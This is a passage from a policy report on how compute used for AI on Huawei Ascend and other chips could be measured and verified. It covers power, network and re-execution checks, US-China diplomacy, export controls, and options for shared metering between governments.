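| Power record and the strictest extra checks | 4.5 × 10^23 |

The worst case is close to 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

Electrical measurements are better at showing what type of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of an Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours and trained a detector only on examples of permitted work. The detector flagged all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared text generation, typically after 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

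This test used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. It also needed a clean recording of permitted work on the owner's hardware. If training happens during that recording, the detector can later miss training without giving any warning. At an Ascend site, inspectors would have to supervise new recordings, including idle periods, for each chip model, and probably repeat them when CANN or the firmware changed.

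They would also need sensors close to the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers the harder case of a single meter for a whole facility, which records the fixed overhead and all the AI workloads added together, plus interference and noise.

#### Network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that would have to cover every link between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector would receive only hashes of the captured data. The owner would keep the data and later have to produce random samples for checking inside a sealed environment, so confidential material would never leave the site.

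Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of taps at the edge of a data centre at less than 0.01% of the facility's cost. The taps should work at an Ascend site much as they would anywhere else, because they don't depend on the type of chip. They are well suited to chatbot services, where requests and answers cross the edge of the data centre. A training run can do weeks of computing with little outside traffic, so observing it more closely would require taps between the servers.

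At an Ascend site, those taps would have to support Huawei's own connections between chips. Huawei's white paper also describes encryption for the networks inside a cluster. Where that encryption is on, a tap would record unreadable data unless the owner supplied the keys or the unencrypted data for the samples.

Limiting the connections between chips would be simpler than recording them. In MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, experiments on AI accelerators showed that low bandwidth between chips affects training and inference differently. Such a limit could make large-scale training impractical while allowing a company to run finished models. It would not count operations, and someone would have to find the right limit for Ascend by experiment.

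#### Running part of the work again

An inspector could also choose random pieces of the declared work and rerun them on a separate, secured cluster. If the outputs match, the owner's description of those pieces is probably correct. The inspector can then calculate the number of operations in them from the matrix shapes, without relying on `cube_fops`. For example, if 100 random steps from a run of 100,000 need 5 × 10^19 FLOP each on average, the whole run needed about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

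For an Ascend site, the separate cluster would almost certainly need the same chip model, CANN version and custom operators. Different hardware or software can round numbers differently, and these small differences can grow until a model produces a different word. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this randomness for finished models. The two sides would still have to agree on how close a match must be, and on what to do when a mismatch could be either a fault or a violation.

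The inspector also would not have to trust the secured Ascend chips completely. Cankaya separates the powerful hardware that repeats the work from small, simple devices that compare the results and control what leaves the building. Each side can supply its own devices. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

Repeating samples can expose a false description of the declared work, but it can't reveal a second job that the owner never declared. Power measurements address this gap, which is why Kimpson and colleagues' limit is much lower when the inspector can use both methods. An Ascend count could then serve as a further check, since a mismatch between the chip's total and the total from the repeated samples would show the inspector where to investigate.

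All three methods still need development. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and external monitoring until engineers make substantial progress. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, concludes that verifying rules for data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort.

### Other Chinese accelerators

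Huawei's main Chinese competitors also have monitoring and profiling tools. Cambricon has `cnmon` for device status and CNPerf for profiling. Hygon, whose software resembles AMD's, has `hy-smi` and `hipprof`. Moore Threads has `mthreads-gmi` and the Moore Perf profilers. Two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, have the status tools `mx-smi` and `ixsmi`, respectively.

These tools show that the manufacturers can read utilization and other device data. It is unclear whether any of the manufacturers sign their readings, keep lifetime totals or define operation counts more precisely than Huawei does. An inspector would have to test each product separately.

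An agreement that metered only Ascend chips would miss computing done on other brands at the same site. Newer training methods make this gap more serious, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, because they let different types of hardware train the same model. An owner could add older, unregistered chips to a metered cluster and exceed a compute threshold even though the Ascend readings were correct.

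## Would China, Huawei and other governments agree to shared metering?

Neither China nor the United States has agreed to anything close to shared metering. Inspections and meters built into chips would provide the strongest evidence, but both look out of reach for now. A joint measurement standard is more plausible, because both countries could measure compute the same way without disclosing the results.

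### How much would a total without Ascend miss?

Ascend chips now run commercial AI services on a large scale. In September 2026 Huawei said that more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes had been deployed and that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of chips connected fast enough to work almost like one machine. If each 910C supernode has the full 384 chips, those deployed contain at least 384,000 chips in total.

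The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a prominent Ascend user, serves its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 and published the code for this on 1 December 2026. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) gives the company's figures for two hours of operation. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each card earned about ¥118 ($17) per hour. Calculating the number of operations from these figures would require more information about the model and the load on each card.

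Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, two months after the domestic launch (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). If a Brazilian company rented Ascend chips from Huawei in Singapore, then Brazil, Singapore and China could all count the same job, or each could leave it to the others. A shared total needs a rule for which country counts a job, based on where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them.

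Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. By peak performance, the 2026 chips equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's own output that year equals 23 million. A total that left out Ascend would miss only 3.7% of the two companies' new computing power in 2026, which hardly matters to someone tracking worldwide growth.

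It matters much more for a limit on training runs, where the question is how much computing could take place on chips that nobody counts:

**uncounted FLOP = H100-equivalents × peak FLOP/s of an H100 × efficiency × seconds**

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in FP16. At an assumed efficiency of 40%, Huawei's 2026 chips could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, which is 90 times the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

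No single training run would use all these chips, but one data centre could cross the threshold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 910B and 910C chips equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s. At the same efficiency, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in under four days and 10^26 in 36 days. If a meter covered only American chips, a run far above a limit could take place at Horinger even if every metered company complied.

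The gap would be largest for China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

### The H20 dispute

China's government has already objected publicly to monitoring features in American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator feared someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The United States had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier.

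The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had such features. It cited a call by US lawmakers to make tracking compulsory, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) attributes the summons mainly to the American tracking plans. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese ones. A summons is not a penalty, but a formal security review can follow. After the American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products.

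A counter that only adds up operations can't locate a chip or switch it off, so the Chinese complaint doesn't apply directly to metering. But a trustworthy meter must identify the chip and send signed messages to an outsider, as a tracking system must. If Huawei designed the meter, China would have much less reason to fear an American backdoor, but the United States would have a reason to doubt the readings.

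The American bill behind the dispute, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where exported chips are, in order to stop smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating it in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The checks wouldn't count operations, and the bill wouldn't cover chips that Huawei makes in China.

### Export controls and secrecy

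Export controls give Huawei a motive to hide how many chips it makes. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and that another 80,000 depend on smuggled memory for the 950DT. Together these make up a third of the year's output. A register of every Ascend chip would show American officials how well the controls work and help them find the gaps.

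The controls also keep changing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they aren't allowed to buy. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, stresses that it also covers data centres in third countries.

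To comply with the rule, a data centre will have to find out who its customers are and roughly how much they use. A shared meter would need similar records. But the records kept under this rule help to deny computing power to China, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect the same purpose behind any American request for data. The rule may also push Chinese customers towards Ascend, and a meter on American chips would then miss more computing.

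Nvidia may have few sales left to lose in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said this was because China is trying to build its own chips. If he is right, the United States can't expect to trade access to Nvidia chips for access to Ascend data.

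Outsiders currently have to estimate what a register would record. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger combined satellite images, company statements and information on chip supply with a model of the cooling equipment. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without a scheme that requires providers to identify their customers.

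American companies also keep some chip sales figures private. Epoch AI had to build its worldwide database of chip sales partly from financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact numbers often aren't public, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A demand for full Ascend figures would be hard to justify if Nvidia and Google didn't publish theirs.

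### What have the two governments agreed?

Earlier talks between the United States and China on AI have produced little. Their first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding covers one type of decision and requires no data about anyone's computers.

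The Geneva meeting also had a practical flaw, in that the American side sent technical experts while the Chinese side sent political and foreign policy officials, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out. Talks about metering would fail with such a mismatch, because each side needs someone who understands technical measures such as busy cycles.

**September 2026.** After a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". Both give the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither mentions computing power or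 an exchange of measurements.

The channel is equally undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it's unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what the two sides would tell each other. It could still eventually help with metering. If a data centre's count suddenly stopped, the other government could ask whether there was a fault before assuming a violation. But the two sides would first have to agree that a missing count is an incident.

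In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump argued that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, a goal that a government can support without opening its data centres to inspectors.

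Bessent described one concrete result, an agreement that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. But Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Counting operations couldn't verify the agreement anyway, because the chips do the same arithmetic whether or not a person approves the result.

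Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman describes a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Metering fits that description fairly well, since each government would like to know what the other is computing, though each would also like to reveal as little as possible.

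### China's own count

China already measures computing power for domestic purposes. The Chinese term is 算力计量. Officials publish national totals, and the "East Data, West Computing" programme sends work from the crowded eastern provinces to data centres in the west.

The published totals measure the machines' peak speed rather than the work they have done. According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), China had reached 788 EFLOPS in FP16 by June 2025 (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second), and the market research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. IDC's figure is equivalent to about a million H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each.

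Epoch AI's estimate is surprisingly close to the Chinese tally. It put Chinese ownership at just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about 25% of the world total, so the total was about 20 million and Chinese owners had about 1 million. The match could be a coincidence, because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and may not cover the same machines as the Chinese tally. Tao also cites an older Epoch AI estimate of 15% for China. Part of the difference between the two Epoch AI estimates could be real, since Epoch AI found that China's share had fallen over time.

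China's own figures show why a common unit is necessary. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS in FP32, but China's June total of 788 EFLOPS is in FP16. If the machines run FP16 twice as fast as FP32, that total is 394 EFLOPS in FP32, and China had already met its target. If they run it four times as fast, the total is 197, far short of the target.

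Scheduling gives China a practical reason to measure use as well as capacity. An operator who sends a job from Shanghai to Inner Mongolia needs to know which chips are free, and the data centre that does the work needs a record to charge for it. If one network contains Ascend, Nvidia and Cambricon chips, its operators also need a way to convert use of one type into equivalent use of another. China therefore has to solve much of the conversion problem even if it never signs an international agreement.

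NPU Exporter and Huawei Cloud already collect most of the data needed for a rough usage report, and adding up the readings by country would not be technically difficult. Huawei has no known obligation to show the totals to a foreign government, and it doesn't seem to have taken a public position on shared metering.

| Development | What it commits anyone to | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
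| Dialogue of September 2026 | The two governments, to exchange views | Exchanging measurements |
| Incident channel | The two governments, to set one up | Which incidents count, and what to report |
| Shenzhen talks | Human involvement in major military actions, according to Bessent | Any way to check this, or any count of computing |
| China's national totals | No one outside China | Work performed, and figures for individual sites |
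| Huawei's telemetry | No one | Disclosure to outsiders |

### What form could shared metering take?

| Form | Who would disclose | What they would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports in a common format | Cloud providers and AI developers | Chip types and numbers, hours of use, operations by number format |
| Joint measurement standard | Chipmakers | Definitions of counters, counting rules, peak speeds |
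| Inspection by a neutral body | Owners of data centres | Sites, chip inventories, job records |
| Meters built into chips | Chipmakers and owners | The meter's design, and signed totals for each chip |

#### Voluntary reports

Reports would be the quickest to start, since companies could fill them in with the tools they have. Nvidia might not object, since its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* endorses performance monitoring as long as the user knows about it and consents. DeepSeek's release shows that a Chinese company will sometimes publish operating figures from Ascend chips when this makes it look good.

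A reader could reject such a report if its total exceeded what the hardware can perform, but could not detect under-reporting. DeepSeek and Huawei built a 128-card system from Ascend 950 chips. Even if all of them were the fastest 950DT, at 547 TFLOPS, the system could perform at most 1.8 × 10^23 FP16 operations in 30 days, so a report of 10^24 for that period would have to be wrong. But if the true number was 10^23 and the company reported 10^22, the report would look normal. Voluntary reports are therefore useful for statistics but would do almost nothing to enforce a limit.

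#### A joint standard

A standard would require Huawei to publish the formula for `cube_fops` and the core counts of its chips, and Nvidia, AMD and Google to explain their own counts in the same terms. Nobody would have to reveal how many chips they had made or what those chips were doing. That avoids the conflict over smuggled memory and most of the conflict over commercial secrets.

It also suits the early stage of the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to settle at most some basic terms at their first meeting, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. If the two governments used training compute in that definition, they would need a rule for counting it, including how to treat padding and 8-bit numbers.

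DeepSeek's published code would be convenient for a test because it supports both Nvidia's SM100 chips and Ascend. Engineers in both countries could run the same model on the same prompts, each on hardware they already have, and compare the operation counts. The code leaves out parts of DeepSeek's live service, such as its cache system, so the test would cover only the model's arithmetic.

Trump's opposition to global regulation is the most obvious political obstacle. His administration might accept a shared unit of measurement because it doesn't limit what anyone may do. But it could also see a standard as the first step towards a limit, and it would be partly right, since most proposals to limit AI computing need a standard way to measure it.

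#### A neutral inspectorate

Inspectors could keep the details confidential and publish only a total for each country, or only whether any training run had exceeded a threshold. They might not need to visit thousands of places, since eleven sites the size of Horinger would hold all the computing power Huawei is producing in 2026. However, nobody outside China knows how concentrated the chips are.

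The inspectors would still see things that owners want to hide. An inspector who opens an Ascend server may be able to tell who made its memory. A teardown of the 910C found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. China would probably want a guarantee that such findings could not lead to new sanctions, and it is hard to see how a neutral body could give one on behalf of the US government.

Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the bill's text, objects that the Chip Security Act allows only "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move chips before a visit. Random inspections at short notice would be harder to evade, but they would require far more trust from a government that must let foreigners into its largest data centres.

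Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered anything like shared metering. Xi has called for coordination, but Trump has rejected global regulation, which makes an agreement less likely.

#### Meters built into chips

A built-in meter would require the most from chipmakers. Huawei would have to change its firmware and let foreign experts examine the design, and Nvidia would have to do the same with Chinese experts.

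Americans disagree about requiring features in chips, though their debate is about chips' location, not counting operations. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress and a physicist, sponsors the Chip Security Act and says the technology exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Foster that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

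Nvidia publicly objects to kill switches and other controls that work without the user's consent. A meter that only counts would not be a kill switch, but the owner couldn't refuse one that an agreement made compulsory. China's regulator could raise the same objection to a compulsory meter in an American chip as it did to tracking in the H20.

Even if both governments agreed tomorrow, the meters would come too late for many chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei will have made 2.3 million Ascend chips in 2025 and 2026 alone. Unless Huawei could add a meter through a firmware update, these chips would remain unmetered until their owners replaced them.

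### Could other governments start alone?

A country that hosts both American and Chinese cloud services could require every provider to report usage in the same format as a condition of operating there. It wouldn't have to wait for the United States and China to reach an agreement. Huawei would have a commercial reason to comply, because it wants foreign customers for its Ascend 950 service.

The host country could check the reports against electricity bills and import records, and could send its own inspectors. It could infer little from its total about computing inside China or the United States, but it would learn whether companies can fill in the same form for Ascend and Nvidia chips.

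Such a country would have to handle the politics carefully. The American rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up in China. A government there might welcome a usage report as proof that its data centres aren't helping Chinese companies evade the controls. Huawei and its Chinese customers would then have good reason to ask who else would read the report.
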